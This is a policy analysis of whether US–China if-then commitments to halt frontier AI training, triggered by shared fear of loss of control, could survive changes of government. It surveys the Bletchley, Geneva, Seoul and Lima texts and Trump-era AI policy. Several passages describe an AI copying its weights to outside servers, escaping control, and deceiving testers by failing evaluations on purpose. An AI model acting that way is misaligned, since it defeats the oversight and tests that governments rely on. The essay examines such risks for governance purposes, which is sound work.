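# Would AI halt triggers based on shared US and Chinese fears survive political change?

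## What a shared-fear halt trigger is and what it would have to survive

A halt trigger is a condition under which governments have committed in advance to stop training their most capable AI systems. AI policy researchers call this kind of promise an if-then commitment, in which the parties act only if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. In a late-2024 TIME essay, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory took up the idea from a group of scientists that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and proposed turning it into a treaty between at least the United States and China. Signatories would carry on as before until AI came too close to escaping human control, and would then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders.

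Proposals of this kind rest on a shared fear, meaning a danger that each government wants to prevent even if its own side builds the system. Loss of control fits this definition because if an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop or correct, the country that built it suffers along with everyone else. Officials in Washington also fear powerful AI in Chinese hands, and officials in Beijing fear it in American hands, but those fears are not shared in this sense, and they give each side a reason to speed up.

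### Frontier training

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training the most capable models of the day, called frontier training, takes thousands of specialized chips, which makes it expensive and fairly hard to hide. For that reason, people who want to stop dangerous AI usually want to stop it at this stage.

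The AI frontier keeps moving, so any computing threshold used to define it goes out of date quickly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite an estimate that the computing power behind top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years. Better algorithms meanwhile let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power. European law puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26.

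### One trigger, worked through

Drafters of a halt trigger must decide which capability worries them, what test shows that a model has it, who declares the test met, what must stop, and what ends the halt. A hypothetical trigger shows how much room for argument each decision leaves.

The capability that triggers a halt could come from a list drawn up by Chinese and Western scientists, who met in Beijing in March 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track II talks, which are unofficial talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that do serious damage, and deception of designers or regulators. The first rules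 out any system that can copy or improve itself unless people have expressly approved the step and helped with it.

Self-replication makes a better halt trigger than self-improvement. An AI system that spreads to machines nobody assigned to it is easier to describe, and no government has an obvious use for one. A trigger based on self-improvement would also start with a dispute over whether someone had already tripped it, because in September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity, wrote that AI had already shown a trend of recursive self-improvement. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the passage. It is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that favors a halt.

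The scientists in Beijing asked researchers to work out tests before the danger became real and put the burden of proof on developers, but they set no test themselves. Suppose testers place a model in a sealed imitation of the internet, with servers for rent and a little money to spend. The model passes if, in at least two attempts out of ten, it copies its own weights to an outside server and keeps the copy running for a day without human help. These numbers are invented and negotiable, and each one affects how soon the halt comes.

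Test results are also unstable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that small changes to a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and that Britain's AI safety institute does not regard its own tests as certificates of safety. They also report an argument that failing such a test is fairly good evidence of safety, while passing it is weaker evidence of danger. But a model that can deceive its testers could fail on purpose, so its failure would not be good evidence of safety.

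At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists suggested a partial remedy. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) recommends early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be getting close to a red line, so that stricter checks begin before anyone crosses it. Two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes the thresholds in use as largely qualitative. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to base the trigger for a pause on computing power, which inspectors can measure, because capability tests miss failures that nobody thought to test for. The political drawback is that governments don't fear computing power in itself, so a compute limit can stand in for a shared fear only while both governments believe that training above it brings the danger closer.

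Somebody then has to declare that the test has been met. Scholefield and colleagues would leave this to national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that examine advanced models. They concede that an institute may be able to study only its own country's models in depth, since this work requires security clearances and access to company secrets. If an American institute tests American models, a Chinese institute tests Chinese ones, and a declaration by either binds both countries, each government judges its own companies. A government that has lost interest in the trigger can then block it without renouncing it, by appointing testers who will never declare the test met.

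Now the Chinese institute declares a pass. Both countries stop every training run above an agreed size, including runs at companies whose models were far below the threshold, while existing models stay in use. How disruptive the halt is depends on the agreed size. One draft agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

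The last part of the trigger is the rule for ending the halt, which drafters have paid the least attention to. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed a set of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose had been met. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early. In the imagined trigger, the halt might end when both institutes accept evidence that developers can find and shut down every stray copy. Either government might also withdraw sooner after giving notice, and a new government that wanted out would use this withdrawal clause.

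*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI system escapes and copies itself across rented servers, governments manage to delete all the copies, and countries agree to restrict training only afterwards. A halt trigger is an attempt to have the agreement in place before an escape.

### Why build on fear

In an ordinary arms control bargain, each side gives up something it wants so that the other will do the same. A new leader who thinks their country gave up too much has a motive to leave. Proponents of fear-based triggers hope to remove that motive. A government that believes a self-copying system would threaten its own rule should want to stop training anyway, so it would harm itself by breaking the promise.

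Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They treat loss of control over a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, as a cost to both the developer and its rival. If a state rates that cost high enough relative to the prize for winning, a moratorium becomes its own best choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says more bluntly that AI itself could win the race and all of humanity could lose it.

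If fear alone would make a government stop, it is unclear what an agreement would add. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, comes close to saying that the two countries can do without one for now. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wants each country to reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. He thinks American negotiators should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for looser controls on chip exports, because he doubts that a country would carry out such measures properly if it adopted them as a concession.

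Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the better case for an agreement. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. A halt trigger would create that expectation, but it would not remove all temptation to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a US–China pause in which both sides gain from stopping, yet each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Shared fear can explain why two governments would want a joint halt, but it explains less well why each would comply when the other cannot check, so even a fear-based trigger needs inspection.

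The argument also assumes that successive governments will keep seeing the danger in the same way. Roussel and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They write that states act on the danger they perceive, and their model takes the harm from losing control as given, leaving differences of belief between the players to later work. They add that a party facing a presidential election every four years may make short-term choices that go against the country's long-term interest. Finke expects governments to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than in most other fields.

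A successor government could agree that loss of control would be terrible and still abandon the trigger, because it trusts its own engineers to prevent that outcome or thinks a Chinese (or American) lead would be worse. Roussel and colleagues cite Biden's executive order as a sign of rising official concern, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation does not show that officials stopped being afraid, but a halt trigger works only if they are willing to act on their fear.

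### Four levels of commitment

Understandings between the two governments about an AI risk can reach four levels:

1. Both governments name the risk. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both signed, did this for loss of control.
2. They discuss it, as their officials did in Geneva in May 2024 on AI risks in general.
3. They make matching promises about it. Biden and Xi Jinping came closest in November 2024, when they agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.
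4. They accept a duty to halt.

A halt trigger belongs to the fourth level, and the United States and China have not agreed on any. The Beijing red lines do not reach even the first level, since neither government signed them. According to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials who met the scientists were enthusiastic about the statement. Their enthusiasm is encouraging but commits nobody. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal, urged governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but none is in sight with weeks to go. In July, Sheehan thought binding agreements with real enforcement were probably out of reach for now. A Brookings commentary likewise warns against treating the new government dialogue on AI as a negotiation to limit models.

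Nobody can therefore observe the durability of a halt trigger, meaning whether it keeps its content and effect after a change of leaders, policy or relations between the parties. Researchers can instead study weaker commitments about AI, stronger commitments about other weapons and dangers, and evidence from experts, experiments and models. None of this evidence applies fully to a halt trigger. For example, a declaration may survive several presidents because keeping it requires nothing of them, whereas a duty to halt would impose large losses on the leading companies the day it took effect.

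### Three kinds of political shift

A commitment can come through one kind of political change and fail in another, so it is worth keeping them apart.

A new government is the most visible kind of political change. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents in the spring of 2024 to find common ground. Trump revoked one of the most important American documents before the paper appeared. They also found that a good deal carried over between administrations, such as export controls on chips and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing.

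Policy can also change under the same leader. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Trump's second administration at first avoided the word "safety" when it talked about AI. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, it agreed to a governmental dialogue on AI. That change favored cooperation, but it could be reversed.

Relations can worsen even when leaders and stated policies do not change. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) gives the example of the two known crisis lines between the countries, which date from 1998 and 2008. Both still existed when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, but Beijing ignored such channels during the crisis. Hostility does not always prevent communication. According to Ruhl, American officers reportedly used the military line in 2020 to calm Chinese fears of an attack. A halt trigger would be more vulnerable to worsening relations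 than a hotline, because each side would have to believe the other's test results when it believed little else the other said. A writer for China-US Focus observes that mutual suspicion has mostly kept the two countries from practical cooperation, even on concerns they acknowledge sharing.

### The calendar to 2029

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, with a Republican president in office for two more years. Congress cannot negotiate with Beijing, but it can fund the agencies that would run the tests or deny them money, and a formal treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The Constitution bars Trump from election to a third term, so a different president will take office in January 2029, after the November 2028 election. A trigger agreed in mid-2027 would therefore have to survive a change of US administration about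 a year and a half later.

The main event in China is the Communist Party's 21st national congress, due in the second half of 2027 (Xinhua, *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress*, 2026). Few observers expect a new leader. Loo (2026), in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, reports that Xi is widely expected to seek a fourth term, and Wu (2025), in *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, thinks a forced exit is highly unlikely. Czin (2025), in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term*, sees the question as whether Xi will name an heir, and expects rougher politics inside the party but relatively little change in policy.

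That forecast favors durability on the Chinese side, but a leader who stays can still change course. Since 2017 the party charter has included the principle that the party leads everything, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and Xi later removed presidential term limits from the constitution. With authority this concentrated, a change in Xi's priorities can change national policy without a transfer of power. In July 2026 Xi made AI safety one of the four pillars of a keynote speech in Shanghai, according to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, but he could just as easily make it a lower priority.

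The officials under Xi will change in any case. Wu's *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance* describes a reshuffle of provincial posts in 2026 and 2027 and of the national leadership in 2027 and 2028. Some departures come without notice. Loo reports that the party meeting of October 2026 confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, including Liu Jianchao, the former head of the party's international department. American negotiators could lose their counterparts, and the understandings built with them, while Xi remained in office. They would also have less warning of a policy change in Beijing than Chinese negotiators have of one in Washington, where candidates usually campaign on the policies they plan to reverse.

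## Official texts of 2023 and 2024: what Washington and Beijing agreed on

Between November 2023 and November 2024, near the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the United States and China joined one international declaration on AI, co-sponsored two UN resolutions and held one round of government talks. Biden and Xi also discussed AI at two summits, and each government published its own account, or readout, of the meetings. This is what the two countries had agreed on before American policy changed in 2025, and none of it obliges anyone to stop training a model. The texts also differ in the dangers they name. Beijing accepted language about losing control of AI in the international declaration but left it out of its own readouts.

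### Bletchley

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The participants traced the main risks of frontier models to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it.) They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

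The phrase about control matters most for a halt trigger because it describes a danger to the country that builds the system and Washington and Beijing accepted the same words. It is also vague enough to cover both a chatbot that ignores its instructions and a system that nobody can shut down.

The Bletchley Declaration has no legal force. Governments resolved to identify risks of shared concern and to act on them "as appropriate", through policies that could differ with national circumstances. They said developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety and asked them to test their systems. They set no threshold and did not mention stopping. The declaration therefore reaches the first level of commitment, at which both governments name a risk.

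### Woodside and Geneva in two versions

Two weeks later, on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House gave its account in *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave its own in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House described them in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Chinese government did so in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

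| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woodside, on AI | The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve AI safety through government talks | AI is an area of common interest, like climate change; the presidents agreed to government talks on it |
| Woodside, on technology controls | Washington will keep advanced US technology from undermining its own security | Export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests |
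| Geneva, on the subject of the talks | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI's risks, global governance, and ways to promote AI's development |
| Geneva, on grievances | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions on China in AI |
| Geneva, on what should follow | Open lines of communication, as part of managing competition | A global framework and standards, with the UN as the main channel |

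Only the American readout of Woodside gives danger as the reason for talking. The Chinese readout lists the AI talks as one more item of cooperation, in the same sentence as a working group on illegal drugs. China's account of Geneva does say that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in AI, and that they reaffirmed the consensus their presidents had reached in San Francisco. But the two governments had recorded that consensus differently six months earlier, so reaffirming it did little to settle what they had agreed on.

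The only specific dangers in accounts of the Geneva talks are accusations by one side against the other. Washington worries about the Chinese government misusing AI and Beijing worries about American chip controls, but neither worry is shared. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* led with these complaints. The two governments promised at Woodside to talk and did so in Geneva, which puts the two meetings at the second level, discussion.

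### Why Geneva disappointed

According to *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024), American officials planned to use the talks to discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety", sought no particular deliverables and expected no joint statement. Geopolitechs, which translated a fuller Chinese readout, summed up the meeting as very limited consensus with no agreement or material outcome.

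Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the failure to the delegations' different expertise and aims. Singer, who studies US–China AI relations at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

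The official lists support part of this. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the Chinese side. The American chairs, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both held technology posts. But China also sent people from its science and industry ministries, its main economic planning agency and its internet regulator, so its delegation was not all diplomats. Apart from the chairs, the lists name only agencies, so they don't show how much technical knowledge the delegates had or who did the talking.

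Singer's point about motive is easier to confirm, since Beijing itself reported protesting the US restrictions. Singer also writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, was rejected in 2024. A government that asks for concessions before guarding against a danger seems to regard the precaution as a favor to the other side, though it could also fear the danger and still seek concessions. Either way, American officials had reason to doubt that their counterparts shared their alarm.

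A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

Cooperation went more smoothly in New York, where the texts required less. The UN General Assembly adopted the American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote on 21 March 2024. China was not among the draft's 55 original sponsors but had joined by adoption, when the resolution had 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

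According to the United Nations account of the session, the American representative spoke of many existential challenges from AI while introducing the draft. The draft itself lists milder dangers: discrimination, damage to human rights and to reliable information, wider gaps between rich and poor countries, accidents, and threats from malicious actors. It applies only to civilian AI.

In one clause that comes near the idea of a halt, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Both governments backed this wording. But the clause covers use, not training, each state decides for itself which systems qualify, and the resolution is not binding.

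China followed on 1 July with the UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Beijing wanted richer countries to help poorer ones build and use AI. It had already launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The Assembly again adopted the text by consensus, with American support. The resolution mentions "potential risks and challenges" from badly designed or malicious AI but barely describes them.

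The resolution also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role but criticized a new US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, which he did not think fostered such an environment. China had also combined cooperation with complaints about American restrictions at Geneva in May.

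Both resolutions stay at the first level, and the risks they name are mostly social and economic. Neither government had to give up anything to support them. They are evidence that Washington and Beijing could sponsor each other's AI resolutions, which has some value in a hostile period, but a halt trigger could not be based on their wording.

### Seoul, without China

The United States signed all three documents from the AI Seoul Summit, including the text that came closest to a trigger in these two years, but China signed none of them. South Korea and Britain held the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the Geneva meeting. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three documents with their signatories. Ten countries and the European Union adopted a leaders' declaration and a statement on safety science, and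 27 countries and the European Union adopted a ministerial statement.

The hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, so its absence from the leaders' texts does not amount to a refusal. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministerial statement, for reasons that are unclear. Siddiqui and colleagues treat the missing signature as a hint that the Bletchley consensus had limits.

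The ministers were much more specific than the governments at Bletchley had been. They recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, including by deceiving people or copying itself without explicit human approval. The Beijing red lines of two months before had also covered such self-copying. The ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which these risks would be severe without proper safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Such thresholds would have supplied the condition for a halt trigger, but no government promised in the statement to stop anything once a model crossed one.

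Companies did make a promise of that sort in Seoul. The UK government announced that 16 AI developers had agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the 16 companies, of which only Zhipu.ai, based in Beijing, is Chinese. Zhipu.ai therefore accepted an if-then commitment that its government had not, though the pledge is voluntary and each company judges for itself whether the condition is met.

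### Lima and the nuclear sentence

At a separate summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, participants agreed on a non-binding declaration that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. China declined to join, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

Two months later, Xi accepted much the same principle when he met Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, after the US election and with two months of Biden's term left. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same clause in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Beijing's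 objection in September seems to have had more to do with the forum or the rest of that declaration than with the principle.

Of the AI commitments from these two years, the one to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons best fits the idea of a shared fear, because a machine that launched a nuclear weapon by mistake would be a catastrophe for the country that owned it. The promise also required little change from either military, at least if neither planned to hand over the decision. The sentence itself does not mention AI, and its connection to AI comes from the paragraph around it. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in early warning, targeting or advice to commanders. Neither government offered a way to check compliance.

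The rest of the paragraph differs between the two versions. According to the White House, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The Chinese readout omits these three points but keeps the passages on international cooperation and "AI for good for all". Lima comes closest to the third level, matching promises, but only on a narrow point, and the wording affirms a need without making a commitment.

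### What the two countries wrote for readers at home

Governments write declarations and readouts partly for foreigners, so Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations and compared what each country told its own people about AI risks. Their 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, included laws, standards, corporate white papers and technical reports on new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and coded 430 passages by type of risk and type of government response, using a scheme adapted from AGORA's. Two authors then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed their disagreements.

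They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about the AI they deal with. Privacy was weak. They rated overlap on dangerous capabilities, the group a halt trigger would draw on, as moderate, and the details are uneven:

- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons they saw fairly strong overlap, with more attention on the American side. A 2024 Chinese standard mentioned AI's use in making chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for information on hazardous chemicals and filed the topic under illegal content, near gambling and pornography.
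- On cyberattacks there was some common ground. Chinese rules mentioned AI-written malware, and American documents worried in addition about helping adversaries.
- On self-replication and escape from human control they found some Chinese concern, and far more discussion in the United States.

Overlap was generally lower on what to do about the risks. It was moderate on testing and licensing, and weak on risk assessment and information disclosure, both of which a joint halt would depend on.

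The paper acknowledges that it used no formal measure of agreement between coders, that Chinese drafts kept changing during the research, and that its American half relies heavily on Biden's now-revoked executive order. By its own counts, about 85% of the American passages come from the executive branch, but only about a third of the Chinese passages come from party or state bodies, and nearly half come from companies. Some of the overlap is therefore between the White House and firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose views the Chinese government may not share. The paper is decent evidence that people in both countries were discussing similar dangers, but weaker evidence that both governments feared them.

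### Wording as evidence of fear

An official text shows what a government was willing to accept in public on a given day. After Bletchley, Chinese diplomats could hardly call loss of control an American invention, and a later Chinese government could cite the declaration without embarrassment. But signing required no sacrifice from either government, so it reveals little about how strongly anyone in Beijing or Washington felt about the risks, or what they would have given up to be safe. Singer writes in 2026 that recognition of the most extreme risks "is no longer one-sided", which implies that it was still one-sided in 2024, after both governments had signed.

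Omissions are also an unreliable guide to what each government fears. The Chinese readout of the Lima meeting omits AI safety, although China had endorsed a declaration on the subject a year earlier. Chemical and biological weapons may have been deleted from the Chinese standard because the danger seemed remote, or because it seemed to belong in another document.

A government is less likely to fake a concern when acting on it burdens its own companies. Judged by the rules they imposed at home, Washington was worried about what powerful models could do, while Beijing was worried at least as much about what they might say. Biden's order made developers report very large training runs, whatever the model was for. China made companies register algorithms and submit security assessments when their services could sway public opinion or mobilize people.

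The levels in this table refer to what the two governments did together, so the Seoul statement does not reach any.

| Text or meeting | Dangers named | Form | Level reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse, "issues of control", cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Joint political declaration | First |
| Woodside summit, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI, in the American account only | Separate readouts | Agreement to move to the second |
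| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Discrimination, harm to human rights, inequality, accidents, malicious actors | Non-binding resolution | First, without loss of control |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | AI risks in general, and each other's conduct | Separate readouts | Second |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight, self-replication | Political statement, signed by the US and not by China | None |
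| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Unspecified risks, unequal access to AI | Non-binding resolution | First, barely |
| Lima summit, November 2024 | Loss of human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in separate readouts | Third, on one narrow point |

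## US policy texts of 2025: the turn to dominance and the risks still named

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, two months after the Lima summit, and his administration rewrote American AI policy over the next eight months. Its stated aim was AI dominance, meaning that the United States should lead the world in AI. Officials still named biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers of advanced models, but their main policy texts no longer named loss of control, the danger that matters most for a halt trigger.

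### What there was to drop

Biden's policy was based on the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed two days before the Bletchley summit. The order required developers to report very large training runs, and it defined the models of concern by three dangers. Such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Developers also had to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the order listed self-replication among the subjects to report on.

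In notes that the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published on the order, Paul Scharre called all three dangers somewhat speculative, though he saw early signs of such abilities in existing models.

The order requested information but did not require any company to stop training a model that failed a test. Its only mention of cooperation with rivals was a promise to promote AI safety and security "with other nations, including our competitors". The American position that Trump inherited was therefore already some distance from a halt trigger.

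### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It is the 59th of 78 items listed there, between one on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The opening section justifies the revocations by attacking diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism". It does not mention AI, so the revocation should not be read as a judgment about dangerous models.

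The same document told the national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend which to rescind. The review therefore covered the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which directed the use of AI in national security. In March Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, in force since 2015, would continue, although Biden's AI order, which had amended it, had been revoked.

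The White House issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025) three days after the revocation, making it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The only fault in AI systems that the order mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Agencies had to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. They could keep the rest, so work on weapons and hacking could continue. The order also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

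Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI, but his order measured leadership partly by the safeguards that Americans built and promoted "with the rest of the world", a measure that Trump's order lacks.

### Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). His four main points were American leadership, light regulation, freedom from ideological bias, and jobs. He also said the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025).

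Vance left room for some safety concerns and some international regulation. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece, reports that he conceded that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". Vance also asked for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it.

Vance was blunter about foreign governments. In Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accuses "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech. He also says some authoritarian regimes have used stolen AI to strengthen their militaries. Stancy (2025) reports in *'Deregulatory flavor'* that he cautioned against coordinating with such adversaries on AI. Because these are fears of a rival rather than fears both countries share, they could not support a halt trigger.

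At the end of the Paris summit, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that China was among them. The United States and Britain declined, according to DW (2025). Nine months earlier, in Seoul, the United States had signed the ministerial statement and China had not.

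The Paris statement was a poor test of any government's fears about AI, so the US refusal to sign it is weaker evidence of a reversal than it appears. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, and Xinhua listed public-interest AI and narrower digital divades among the statement's priorities. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. A government could fear losing control of AI and still see no reason to sign. The refusal also did not withdraw the US signature from the Bletchley Declaration.

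### A safety institute without "safety"

The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit, as Just Security notes.

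Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute's work changed less than its name did. It still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and Lutnick's department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is probably harder to fit under "demonstrable" than those risks are. Testers can show that a current model finds a software flaw, but in 2025 the case for fearing loss of control still depended heavily on forecasts about later models.

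The institute matters here because Scholefield and colleagues propose that such national bodies declare that a halt trigger's test has been met. Washington kept a body that could do this, but gave it work likely to make Beijing distrust it. The following month's plan directs CAISI to check Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", whereas the Bletchley Declaration had used alignment to mean alignment with human intent.

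### America's AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it with David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They open by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which they compare to the space race. Most of the plan concerns deregulation, data centers, electricity, workers and exports, but in the introduction they also promise to keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

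The passage closest to a halt trigger, on testing, warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI is to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks.

The plan justifies testing on the grounds that the United States leads, so the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This reasoning is awkward for anyone who wants a halt. Under a halt trigger, a test that found a dangerous capability in an American model would be a reason for both countries to stop, but the plan treats that result as advance notice of what China will soon have, which could just as easily be a reason to hurry.

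A section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" argues that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and similar forums have favored burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It therefore calls on American diplomats to press for "international AI governance approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

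Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* calls this neglected section the crux of US–China diplomacy on AI, but observes that regulation seems to annoy the administration more than China does. The section's wording supports that observation, since it mentions China only in the heading and in one complaint unrelated to catastrophic risk. Neither the section nor the rest of the plan proposes talks with Beijing about dangerous models, though the section does not rule them out.

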